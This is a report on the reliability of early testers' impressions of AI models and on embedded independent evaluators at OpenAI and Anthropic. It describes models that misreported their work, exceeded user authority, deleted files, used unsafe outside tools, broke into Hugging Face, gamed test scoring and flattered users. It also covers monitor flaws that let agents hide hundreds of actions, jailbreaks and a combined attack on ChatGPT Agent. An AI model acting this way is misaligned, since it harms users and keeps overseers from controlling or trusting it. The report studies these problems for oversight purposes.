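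Staff also gave slightly different accounts of the cause. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the case cites Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, who said that the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. Joanne Jang, then head of model behaviour, said that the company hadn't built in enough nuance when it used feedback from users. Both explanations fit OpenAI's own. Testers could notice that the model's behaviour had changed, but they couldn't have identified either cause just by talking to it, so somebody else had to investigate.

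### The tests that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to put GPT-6.1 Astra into ChatGPT and its coding product Codex in October 2026, to do longer and harder tasks with less human help, but shelved it in September because of how it behaved in internal tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report of 28 September that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor. It didn't always accurately disclose what it had done, and it went beyond the tasks that users had authorised without checking with them first. OpenAI had promised to take this kind of behaviour more seriously.

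Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and reporting its work to users. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that, according to Jain, the model also did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, which the article doesn't name.

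Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* explains why the fault may be hard to fix. GPT-6.1 Astra was less likely than earlier models to stop partway through difficult work, a habit OpenAI calls "model laziness". A model that pushes past obstacles is more useful, but sometimes the obstacle is a restriction that the user wants it to respect. In some tests GPT-6.1 Astra turned to outside tools or services when using them could be unsafe. Staff had seen similar persistence in the long-running model that OpenAI described in July.

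The case shows that a developer can act on bad results about a model's behaviour, even only weeks before a launch. It is less clear how much any individual's impression contributed. Two evaluations gave worse results, and testers saw the model overstep its instructions, but the press accounts all rely on one newspaper's report and give no scores. Readers cannot tell from them whether the model fell short of OpenAI's standard narrowly or by a wide margin, or whether OpenAI set that standard before it saw the results.

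OpenAI was also under heavy scrutiny at the time because its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had just backed calls for slower development. Days earlier, the company had halted tool-using work with its most capable models after an agent in training reached a public chatbot from a system that should have been offline. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm after 15 minutes and that the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. According to OpenAI, that agent was a different model from Astra. Releasing a model known to exceed its authority would still have been hard to defend that week, so this decision doesn't establish what OpenAI would do under less pressure.

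OpenAI planned to find out why the model's behaviour had got worse and to keep refining the underlying system, which it might use in later versions of GPT-6.

### Impressions of AGI and the power to declare it

First users also influence what other people believe about AGI. The best-known case is *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper that Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft Research published in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The researchers had tested an early version of the model while OpenAI was still developing it, using problems of their own, partly so that it couldn't repeat answers from its training data. For example, they asked it to write a proof in rhyme and to draw a unicorn in a programming language meant for technical diagrams. They concluded that GPT-4 could reasonably be seen as an early but incomplete version of an AGI. They also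 listed serious weaknesses, including poor planning, and admitted that their approach was subjective and informal.

Critics objected that outsiders could check little of this. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises claims about AI, pointed out that outsiders could not use the version Bubeck's team had tested and that OpenAI had not disclosed its training data. It was therefore hard to rule out that the model had seen similar problems before. Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University saw the paper as a company using the format of research for publicity, and Microsoft was a major investor in OpenAI. The team's examples showed that GPT-4 could do surprising things, but they were much weaker evidence of how reliably it could do them, which matters more for deciding whether it was close to an AGI.

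The paper had no legal effect, but a formal declaration of AGI by OpenAI could once have had a large one. Under a clause in its agreement with Microsoft, Microsoft would have lost its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. When Microsoft invested in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the idea through the companies' later statements.

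The companies therefore needed a way to tell when that had happened. OpenAI's charter described AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which was very open to interpretation. In 2024 The Information reported that a later, undisclosed agreement between the companies used a financial definition, under which OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when it had systems that could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. An employee's impression of a model's intelligence could hardly have met that definition, though someone would still have had to judge how much money the system could make.

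Only OpenAI's board could declare AGI, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*. One party to a commercial contract could therefore decide a question on which much of the contract depended. Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft worried OpenAI might declare AGI too early, and that observers saw this power as a way for OpenAI to end or change Microsoft's rights.

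OpenAI and Microsoft changed the arrangement in October 2025. OpenAI would still declare that it had reached AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration, according to *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* (OpenAI, 2025). The announcement didn't include the experts' names or the test they would apply. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until that verification or through 2030, whichever came first.

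These research rights also covered models that OpenAI meant only for internal use or research. If the panel had verified AGI before the end of 2030, Microsoft would have lost its rights to these models just when they were most valuable. Its rights to released models and products were safer because they ran through 2032 and now included systems built after AGI.

In February 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI said jointly that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it had not changed. Two months later they amended the contract again, and on 27 April both companies published the same summary of the new terms (OpenAI, 2026). Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI continues to pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

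The summary mentions neither AGI nor the expert panel. Willison takes the phrase about technology progress to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies, and notes that The Verge reached the same conclusion. This is the most natural reading, since the payments no longer depend on anyone's verdict, but the companies have not published the contract or said outright that the clause has been removed.

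If Willison is right, OpenAI no longer gains anything from Microsoft by declaring AGI. Greg Brockman's later remark about having reached AGI probably had no effect on what either company owed the other. The change removes a financial reason for OpenAI to announce AGI too early and a reason for Microsoft to resist the claim. It also seems to remove the only known arrangement that would have required independent experts to check a developer's claim to have built AGI.

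## How far first users' impressions can be trusted

Anthropic based much of a safety finding on a survey of 16 staff, while OpenAI launched its GPT-4o update although some testers felt the model was slightly off. It is hard to say whether either choice was reasonable without knowing how often testers are right. The closest evidence comes from programmers who used AI tools already on the market. It casts doubt on whether staff can accurately judge how much a new model helps them, which companies often ask them to do.

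### Judging how much a model helps

Someone who finishes a job with a model's help can only guess how much time it saved, because they never see how long the same job would have taken without it. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) checked such guesses with a randomised trial at METR, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*.

Sixteen programmers took part, all regular contributors to large open-source projects. They listed real tasks that needed doing, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. For nearly all of the 246 tasks, a simulated coin toss then determined whether the programmer could use AI. When AI was allowed, programmers chose their own tools, mostly the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The average task took two hours.

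Becker and colleagues defined the effect of AI as

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI disallowed) − 1

so a negative number means that AI saved time. Before they started, the programmers forecast an S of −24%. Afterwards they thought it had been −20%. The trial's estimate was +19%, meaning that tasks took longer with AI. The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, but the whole interval lies on the opposite side of zero from what the programmers believed. Outside experts did worse. Economists predicted that AI would cut the time by 39%, and machine-learning specialists predicted 38%.

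The programmers had timed their own work, and their records contradicted their impression. Screen recordings suggest how this could happen. With AI, the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. Some said working with AI took less effort. They may have remembered easier work as faster work, although Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence on whether people were trading speed for ease.

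The same programmers misjudged the tool's effect on their work but were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, both with and without AI.

The slowdown is not a general result. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with 96 Google engineers and estimates that AI cut the time for a complex task by about 21%, though with a wide confidence interval. METR's programmers knew their projects extremely well, which left less for AI to contribute, and models have improved a lot since. The programmers' misjudgement is more likely to carry over to first users than the slowdown is, but there is little direct evidence for it. METR knows of only one study that compared people's estimates with a field experiment on the same people, which is METR's own trial of 16 programmers.

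METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for those ten and 4% less for the newcomers. Both confidence intervals include zero, and METR considers the data an unreliable guide to the true effect.

The main problem was that people no longer wanted to work without AI. Some programmers declined to join, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they were holding back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One participant completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people. The trial therefore lost many of the users and tasks that AI helps most, and METR thinks the real speedup was probably larger than it measured. Some programmers also ran several AI agents at once and struggled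 to say how long any one task had taken.

The first trial partly shared this weakness. A participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that they had held back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. The measured slowdown could therefore understate how useful AI is in general. But holding back those tasks doesn't explain why the programmers misjudged the ones they did submit.

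An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), adjusts the second trial for the missing people and tasks. Even with assumptions chosen to favour large gains, it estimates that the later tools sped programmers up by about 20%, roughly the benefit that the first group thought they already had.

A developer running such a trial on a new model may meet the same resistance from its own staff, and the resistance will be stronger the more they like the model. Surveys are easier to run. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and asked separately about the speed and the value of their work. The two can differ because people use AI for things that were not worth doing before. METR's example is a researcher who quickly builds an interactive dashboard that would have taken far longer by hand but isn't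 very important to the project.

The median respondent reported working three times as fast. The median reported gain in value was 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how METR phrased the question. METR's staff, many of whom presumably knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could look at public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. The survey had a low response rate and drew partly on METR's contacts, so its averages may not hold for other technical workers, let alone for staff at AI companies.

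METR guesses that Anthropic's staff have overestimated their gains in a similar way, by counting how long everything they now do with AI would take by hand. This error was on the safe side for Anthropic's purpose, because inflated answers made it more likely to find that a model had crossed its research threshold. When a company is deciding whether a product is good enough to sell, inflated answers make it more likely to approve one that isn't.

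### Failures too rare for a small group to see

Suppose that a model does something seriously wrong once in every 100,000 conversations. This is a realistic order of magnitude: the cover-ups that Anthropic found in Claude Mythos Preview were rarer still. If testers hold 10,000 conversations, each with the same independent risk, the probability that they see at least one failure is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^10,000 ≈ 9.5%

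Suppose a new system fails in a particular way once in every 100,000 conversations. If its first users held 10,000 conversations in total, there would be a more than 90% chance that they never saw the failure and reported that nothing went wrong. They would need about 300,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A public service that handled ten million conversations a day would produce about 100 such failures daily.

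A clean record still puts some limit on the failure rate. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate p at which 10,000 conversations would all go well only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^10,000 = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 in 10,000

The testers can therefore be fairly confident that the model fails less often than that, but they can't rule out a rate of 2 in 10,000, 20 times the rate in the example. A model with that failure rate would show no failures in their test about 14% of the time.

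Real conversations are also not independent. A tester returns to familiar subjects and phrases requests in familiar ways, so 200 conversations with one person reveal less than one conversation each with 200 people. Survey statisticians allow for this with a "design effect", the factor by which similarity within groups shrinks a sample. If 50 testers hold 200 conversations each, and results within a tester correlate at 0.05, the calculation is

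design effect = 1 + (200 − 1) × 0.05 = 10.95

effective sample = 10,000 ÷ 10.95 ≈ 913

The upper bound rises to about 3 in 1,000, ten times higher than before. The correlation of 0.05 is only an illustration, and the adjustment is rough for events this rare, but the calculation shows why having a small team work longer is a poor substitute for adding people. If the same 50 testers each held 400 conversations, the effective sample would grow only from 913 to about 955. If 1,000 people each held ten, it would be nearly 6,900, with half as many conversations in total.

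The arithmetic is too pessimistic in one respect, because it assumes that testers find failures by luck. A skilled tester with some idea of what might trigger a failure can make it far more likely to appear. The calculation applies best to failures that nobody thought to look for. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test, so even a large number of test conversations can be misleading.

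In *AI #176 Part 1*, Zvi Mowshowitz collected early testers' views of GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models, before its public release in July 2026. Some of the testers had used the model for a month or two. One of them, Peter Gostev, thought it beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 "hands down" on robustness and reliability. None of the testers Mowshowitz quoted mentioned that Sol might delete their files.

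Within days of the release, users reported that Sol had deleted their files. Mowshowitz's *Better Call Sol The Workhorse* quotes Matt Shumer, who said that Sol had accidentally deleted almost everything on his Mac, and another user who lost the files that the model was working with. Mowshowitz didn't know how common the problem was. OpenAI had already documented in its formal assessment that GPT-5.6 went beyond what users intended, including by deleting things, more often than GPT-5.5 did. The testers who praised the model publicly didn't mention this fault, though some of them may have seen it and told only OpenAI.

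### The model's effect on its user

A model can also change the judgement of the person assessing it. The most famous example is Blake Lemoine, an engineer in Google's responsible AI group. In 2021 he began testing LaMDA, an unreleased chatbot system, to see whether it produced discriminatory or hateful language. He came to believe that it was sentient. Google's managers considered his evidence and rejected the claim. In June 2022 the company put him on paid leave for breaking its confidentiality rules, and the Washington Post published his story. Google dismissed him the following month.

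Lemoine published an edited transcript of his conversations with LaMDA. Early in it, he told the system that he assumed it would like more people at Google to know that it was sentient, and asked whether this was true. It agreed. When the Washington Post's reporter asked LaMDA whether it thought of itself as a person, it said no. Lemoine said this was because she had never treated it like a person, so it had acted like the robot she seemed to want. That explanation weakens his own case too, since LaMDA may equally have acted like the person he seemed to want, and each of them could have found evidence for the view they started with.

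Most of his colleagues weren't persuaded, so one tester's conviction didn't become the company's view. Models have since become much better at persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people that compared AI systems with human persuaders. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a person or an AI that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

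The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, with cash prizes for the best. The debaters had chosen the topics and spent about eight hours each on paid research. They shifted opinions by 8.3 points compared with the control group, and the AI systems shifted opinions by 4.6 points more. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The gap disappeared when Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at human speed and length.

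They think the AI's advantage came from how much information it could put into a conversation. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 under the limits. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones. Participants were also poor at spotting inaccurate claims. Whether they felt their partner had lied or made things up had almost no relation to how much of what the partner said was wrong.

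When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable.

Hackenburg and colleagues mention that AI might influence the people who audit it, but their experiments didn't test this. Their participants were paid volunteers who discussed public policy for a median of 14 minutes and didn't know whether their partner was human. The researchers had also instructed the AI to persuade. A developer's employees should be harder to persuade, because they know the model is an AI, have seen earlier versions fail, and are judging the model itself. But they may use the model every day for weeks, and the experiments didn't test whether repeated conversations build up an effect.

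The finding about inaccurate claims is probably the most relevant to testers. Staff who ask a model whether it has finished a task properly rely on its account unless they check the work. Some of an AGI's work could be too difficult for testers to check, and they might then have to judge it mostly by a fluent, detailed explanation. This is extrapolation, but it gives developers a reason to ask testers what they verified as well as what they thought.

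### Incentives to praise

Just before GPT-5.6 became generally available, an OpenAI employee who posts as roon warned about the praise it was receiving. According to Mowshowitz, roon said that people with early access are a highly biased group. The warning is more credible because roon's employer benefited from the praise.

Many early users praised GPT-5.6. Axios' *GPT-5.6 buzz builds with launch imminent* (2026) reported the day before the release that early reviewers were praising the model's speed, creativity and mathematics. Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch* described people with early access as generally enthusiastic. So many of them posted at once that *The Sol Also Rises* compared the moment to the lifting of a non-disclosure agreement.

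Confidentiality terms limit what outsiders can learn from such posts. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, disclosed that he had been asked not to share demonstrations until after the launch. He could say that Sol was very good, but readers couldn't yet see the work he based that opinion on. Companies have ordinary reasons for wanting to show their products first, but these restrictions mean that early users' opinions circulate before the evidence for them.

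Early testers also have reason to fear losing their access, which lets a writer publish before everyone else and gives a software company time to adapt its products. Even if nobody threatens them, testers can see that they might not be invited again after a harsh review. OpenAI said in its GPT-5.6 announcement, quoted by Willison (2026), that it had told the US government who was taking part in the limited preview. Participants might therefore worry about their standing with officials as well.

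Some early users publish reservations despite these pressures. Willison, a programmer with early access to Sol, called it very competent but said it hadn't yet struck him as better than Fable at complex coding. Gostev thought Fable was more intelligent and told readers that Sol was "not AGI". Another early tester, the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto, preferred Sol for most work but found Fable better at difficult debugging. He added that he had no financial ties to either company. Public reviewers like these depend on their readers' trust, which gives them a reason to be candid that an anonymous employee or a business partner may lack.

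Employees often have more at stake. Many hold shares in the company, which a successful launch can make more valuable. They may also have friends who spent months on the model, and reporting a problem could delay everyone's work. Contracts can discourage criticism more directly. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI said it had never taken such equity back, and it dropped the terms. The agreements restricted what former employees could say in public, so they are weak evidence about what current staff told their managers.

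The direction of an employee's bias also depends on the question. An employee has reasons to say yes when asked whether a new model is impressive, but may have reasons to say no when asked whether it can replace a junior researcher. A yes to that question could bring new safety requirements, and it is uncomfortable to say that a model could do a colleague's job. A manager who discounted every favourable answer would correct the first bias but could make the second worse.

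Unlike the public, managers can read complaints that testers don't post publicly. They can also collect opinions before testers have heard what their colleagues think, and let people report problems anonymously.

### When impressions add information

A test covers only what its designer thought to measure, so experienced users notice things that tests miss, as OpenAI's testers did with GPT-4o. A user of Sol quoted in *Better Call Sol The Workhorse* noticed that the model often settled on one option in its visible reasoning and then recommended another in its answer. A test that scored only the final answers would not have shown this, though the user couldn't tell what it meant.

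A tester's observation is most useful when it describes something specific that the tester saw. One documented case of a model deleting files without permission proves that this can happen, even if the tester is biased or atypical. Many pleasant conversations prove much less, for the reasons given in the sampling calculation. It therefore makes sense for a developer to take one person's detailed complaint more seriously than the general satisfaction of fifty people, at least until someone has investigated the complaint.

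Testers are also more informative about work they know well and can check. One of Sol's early users, a lawyer who posts as prinz, claimed that Sol could replace an associate of any level in legal research, provided that all the relevant law was publicly available online. He called this a very narrow claim. The claim is more useful than another tester's remark that the model has excellent judgement, because a second lawyer could check it by using Sol for the same kind of research.

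Experienced users can reach opposite conclusions. Dan Shipper found Sol a much better writer than Fable, but Gostev thought Fable was better "hands down". Shipper's example was marketing emails, while Gostev complained that Sol struggled to explain things to him simply. Both may have been right about their own work. Averaging their scores would hide the difference, so a developer learns more by asking each tester what they used the model for.

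People also judge a model against the last one they used, which makes comparisons between models less reliable. Gostev tracked how often he was rude to OpenAI's coding tool. The rate was 4–5% while GPT-5.5 was his usual model, fell to 1–2% while he tested Sol, and rose to 7% when he went back to GPT-5.5. As far as his account shows, GPT-5.5 had not changed, but he had become less patient with it. This is one person's informal measure, but the effect is plausible. Another early user, whose team had worked with Sol before trying Fable, advised caution about his first impression of Fable because people favour the model they already like.

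Developers can reduce this problem by hiding which model is which and varying the order in which people try them. They can also turn a tester's hunch into a test that others can repeat. After Sol's release, Riley Goodside asked models to read "handwriting" that was actually random scribbles. Fable replied that it couldn't read them, while Sol reliably made up an answer, even on high settings. Without such a test, people might have had only a vague feeling that Sol bluffs, but anyone could repeat this one in a few minutes.

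METR recommends that AI companies studying productivity define their questions carefully and put them to managers or productivity researchers, who may give less biased answers than the people doing the work. It still considers surveys useful because they are cheap, easy to run inside a company, and able to cover matters that are hard to measure in other ways. METR also wants to survey the same people again to compare the gains they expected with those they later report. A developer could similarly record its testers' doubts before each launch and compare them with what happens afterwards. After several releases, it would have some idea of which testers' doubts justify delaying a launch.

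## Independent evaluators with access before release

Outside evaluators usually lack the personal stake in a launch that can bias a developer's staff, but the developer decides which version they test, for how long and with what information, and they may need its approval to publish. These terms changed considerably in the autumn of 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI started to bring evaluators into the companies' offices.

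### From access to publication

The evaluator and the developer first agree on a question, such as whether a model can break into a computer network or whether it hides what it is doing. A narrow question can get a firm answer, but that answer doesn't cover other risks, since a model that is bad at hacking may still deceive its users.

The developer then supplies one or more versions of the model. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside assessors of its o3 model received both early checkpoints and final launch candidates. Testing an early checkpoint leaves time to fix the problems evaluators find, but the finished model may behave differently.

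Evaluators can test a model without its safeguards to learn what it could do for someone who got past them, or with its safeguards to learn how hard they are to get past. Results from the second kind of test apply only to the exact configuration tested. Before releasing GPT-5.5 in 2026, OpenAI changed its safeguards to fix a weakness. It said outside testers had confirmed that the final version blocked every serious jailbreak (a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) they had verified for cyberattacks. But the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, couldn't properly test that version. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release.

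OpenAI has warned that a claim about a model's abilities is only as strong as the effort made to bring them out. Running every model in the same standard software lets evaluators compare models fairly, but they may underestimate a model that works better with other tools.

Some of the most useful evidence is in the model's reasoning, the text that many models write before they answer. Developers often show customers only a summary of this text. In the full version, an evaluator may find signs that the model detected the test or planned to cheat. The developer's staff can also tell evaluators which results surprised them and which tests they never ran.

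Evaluators may also want to keep their test questions secret from the developer. A company that can read the questions on its own servers could train a model to answer them, even by accident. MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes work on secure computation that could prevent this, and quotes Google DeepMind staff who write that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The staff expect this secrecy to matter most in tests of cyberattack skills and in tests by governments.

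After the tests, the developer usually reviews the report. OpenAI gave METR generous access for its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, providing the final model, a "railfree" version, the raw reasoning text and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR (2026) disclosed that it had worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post. This doesn't mean that OpenAI changed anything, but if the post doesn't mention a problem, readers can't tell whether METR didn't find it or OpenAI didn't let METR mention it.

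### Where a tester can take a concern

Nathan Labenz, an entrepreneur who now hosts a podcast on AI, was one of GPT-4's outside testers in 2022. He published his account in November 2023, days after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. Labenz first got the model as a business customer, then asked to join the safety testing and spent about two months on it. The early version did almost anything he asked, however harmful. OpenAI later gave the testers a version it expected to refuse such requests, but Labenz got past the refusals with simple tricks. He thought that many of the other testers were barely taking part and that OpenAI gave them little guidance.

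Labenz consulted people he trusted in AI safety and then spoke to a member of OpenAI's board. By his account, the board member had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 but had never used it. OpenAI soon removed Labenz from the programme for discussing the model with outsiders. The board member thanked him for his feedback, but said they had heard he had been indiscreet and that they would handle the matter internally.

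This is only Labenz's account, and OpenAI was entitled to enforce its confidentiality rules. He also didn't know what other safeguards the company was planning, and he later spoke more favourably of how it handled the launch. Still, he had found a real gap, because a tester who doubted the company's safety work could officially complain only to the people doing it, and the board relied on those same people to tell it whether the tester was credible.

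OpenAI has since given at least one evaluator a better way to raise concerns. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce, a non-profit research lab, can take disagreements about access or redactions to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also raise concerns with the committee directly, and the committee will receive its full findings, including anything OpenAI removes from the public version. In 2022 Labenz had to find a board member himself, and it was unclear whether he was allowed to talk to one.

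### Short tests in 2025 and what has changed

Labenz had two months with GPT-4, but by 2025 some evaluators had far less time. Outside reviewers have had anywhere from less than a week to more than 20 working days, and some models have been released without any outside review. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reported METR's complaint that its work on o3 and o4-mini was rushed compared with its work on the earlier o1. METR thought o3 could have scored higher if testers had put more effort into drawing out its abilities.

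A short test is therefore weak evidence that a model can't do something. Even in its limited time with o3, METR noticed that the model tended to manipulate tests to improve its score. OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety.

Apollo Research declined to provide any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Its *Scheming research* page records the refusal without explaining it, but Anthropic's system card gives the reason. Apollo had seen no egregious misbehaviour in preliminary tests, but the model often remarked that it was probably being tested. Apollo thought it would learn little about the model's real behaviour without new experiments, which would take considerable time. A refusal like this is more informative than a reassuring assessment based on tests the evaluator doesn't trust.

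Evaluators have not had steadily more time since then. METR had three weeks with GPT-5 in the summer of 2025, while Apollo got its first version of Opus 4.6 less than two weeks before release, according to the same system card. The larger change is that some evaluations no longer depend on a launch date.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed companies instead of individual models. Each participant gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw reasoning, and answered questions about how staff used and monitored AI. METR plans to repeat the exercise periodically. A regular schedule avoids the rush before a launch and covers models that a company may never release. However, METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved which non-public facts it could disclose.

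METR also tests some models independently. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* labels its work on the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as done without the developer's involvement. Nobody could veto those results, but METR could begin only after the models were public.

### Government institutes as testers

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) both test models by agreement with the developers. Both have government backing and less need than a small non-profit to stay on good terms with any one company. But a government institute may still not get the version it needs, as AISI's experience with GPT-5.5 shows. The 30-day government access period under the US executive order of June 2026 is separate from these agreements.

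Independent testers can find attacks that combine two specialisms, which the people who build a product may be slow to think of. CAISI found one in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can carry out tasks on a computer. The attack combined ordinary software flaws with weaknesses in the AI itself, and it got past several of OpenAI's protections about half the time. CAISI used ChatGPT Agent to help find the flaws, and OpenAI says it fixed them within one business day of CAISI's report.

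Testing can also cause the kind of harm it is meant to detect. In August 2026 AISI told OpenAI that, during a routine cyber evaluation, models from OpenAI and another lab had in some cases gone beyond the scope of the test. OpenAI responded with plans for stricter monitoring and clearer rules on when to stop a test and whom to tell. These precautions seem sensible, but they also give developers another reason to limit what outsiders may do with their most capable models, which are the ones that most need outside testing.

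### Evaluators inside the company

Evaluators who receive only a model can't see how the company trained it or how the model behaved when staff used it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI let a few outsiders look at this sort of evidence on its premises.

Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, investigated the July break-in at Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents had taken part. Their access came after the harm was done and was at first limited to two days on site. OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). METR's August report concluded that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the agents' test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

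The investigators had so many records to examine that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered much less reliable than human researchers. Greenblatt wrote afterwards that the agents' analyses were often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. The inquiry gave the public an account that didn't come only from OpenAI, but its details deserve less confidence than if people had read most of the evidence. More days on site would have helped only partly, because no small team could read everything that a large group of agents writes.

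The other exercise, from 21 July to 11 August, tested how well OpenAI could monitor its agents. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. They were escorted and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. They found several flaws, including one that agents could have exploited to hide hundreds of actions from the monitor.

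The day before the exercise began, OpenAI had reported no recent serious evasion by its long-running model under a new monitor. The system METR and Redwood examined may not have included that monitor, but their result is still a good reason not to rely on a developer's count of what its monitors catch, because actions that never reach a monitor can't appear in the count.

OpenAI said that it had fixed all the flaws affecting the safeguards it was using, but the two organisations hadn't verified this. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report and agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the organisations weren't free to reveal what it had removed. Some secrecy was reasonable, since details of a flaw could help someone exploit it, but outsiders had little evidence for judging the findings.

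Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a more permanent arrangement in September 2026. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he committed Anthropic to bringing independent evaluators into the company. Altman responded on 12 September by pledging that OpenAI would do the same and give the evaluators "employee-like access".

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work. Its six members have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, citing TechCrunch, adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues working on the same risks.

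METR can publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic may ask it to remove information only of certain kinds, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may then tell the public what kind of information it removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified.

Anthropic has created three levels of access for independent evaluators, and METR is the only organisation at the highest. Evaluators at the top two levels can publish without Anthropic's approval. Those at the lowest level, such as the biosafety non-profit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need permission to publish.

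METR published a report in early November on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of new models. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) says that the findings prompted concern about how close companies were to having AI build its own successors, and that some people in the field called for new regulation. Anthropic's evaluator had drawn public attention to a risk in the company's work, and a more cautious company might have tried to prevent that publicity.

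### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI linked the agreements to its commitments under the September White House accord. Each agreement has its own terms.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six people from Apollo to work inside OpenAI for four months. They will investigate whether models try to undermine the methods that keep them or their successors under control. They will also study whether training encourages this, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether it would be noticeable in the models' reasoning. For the first stage, OpenAI will show them selected models, including unreleased ones, along with training data, monitoring systems and records of suspicious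 behaviour. OpenAI can withhold information for security reasons, to protect intellectual property, or because sharing it isn't technically feasible.

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence that supports a conclusion, but can't do so merely because a finding is unfavourable. Under the terms quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

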